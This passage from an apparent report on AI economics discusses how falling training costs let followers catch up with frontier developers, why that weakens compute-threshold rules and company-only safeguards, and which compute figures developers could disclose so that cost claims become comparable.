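*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data and computing power for training as further possible bottlenecks. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. The price of one training run isn't enough to tell whether any of these bottlenecks would slow or stop one.

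### Why cheap catch-up matters anyway

Capabilities can spread quickly even if the frontier advances at a constant pace. Suppose a leading company spends $1 billion to reach a new capability, and the cost for followers falls tenfold each year, to $100 million after one year, $10 million after two and $1 million after three. At first only a few companies could afford to train such a model, but three years later thousands of organisations could.

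This matters most for dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI gives the example of models that could help novices develop biological weapons. Soon after the leading companies had such models, novices might have enough computing to train their own. Safeguards that only the leading companies apply would then protect people for a limited time. If a company publishes its model's weights, others don't have to pay for training.

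Algorithmic progress also weakens rules based on training compute. If the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of four each year, then after two years a run just below a fixed FLOP threshold could produce a model that would once have taken about 16 times the threshold. Barnett warns that governments may become unable to monitor all the computing that matters.

Catching up is easier than overtaking. *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference through efficiency, and concludes that distillation probably narrows the gap several-fold but doesn't close it. Leaders can copy published methods too, and they keep advancing while a follower trains its next model. Still, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months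 of its release. Low catch-up costs are therefore good evidence that a lead won't last long, but poor evidence of how fast the leader is advancing.

### Disclosures that would make claims comparable

Much of the uncertainty about M1 comes from a few missing numbers. MiniMax gave the number of chips and weeks for reinforcement learning but not for pre-training, and it didn't say how many tokens the model wrote during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek gave more detail about V3 but no GPU-hours for its earlier research. A useful disclosure would include:

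| What to disclose | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| GPU-hours and chip type for every stage, including the base model and restarts | what the final training cost at any rent |
| Active parameters, tokens processed and number format | FLOP and utilisation |
| Research compute for the period, with a list of the models it supported | how much exploration lay behind the final runs |
| Outside models used for data or grading, with the number of tokens | how much the developer may owe to distillation |
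| Scores on new tests that played no part in training decisions | whether the model's ability extends beyond familiar benchmarks |

*A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026), a small academic study, reports that its four main training runs used at most 768 H100-hours. It also lists what its headline compute figure excludes, such as preliminary runs, exploratory ablations and discarded software. Like DeepSeek's caveat, the list doesn't give GPU-hours for the excluded work. Even a rough total would let readers compare the compute used for exploration with that used for the main runs.

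Companies have less reason to be so open, since disclosing their research spending can reveal their plans to competitors. Denain and Wu found that stock market listings were the best source of data so far, and hoped for more when OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic listed their shares. But company accounts report spending by period rather than by model, so outsiders would still need each run's GPU-hours to work out what a particular model cost.
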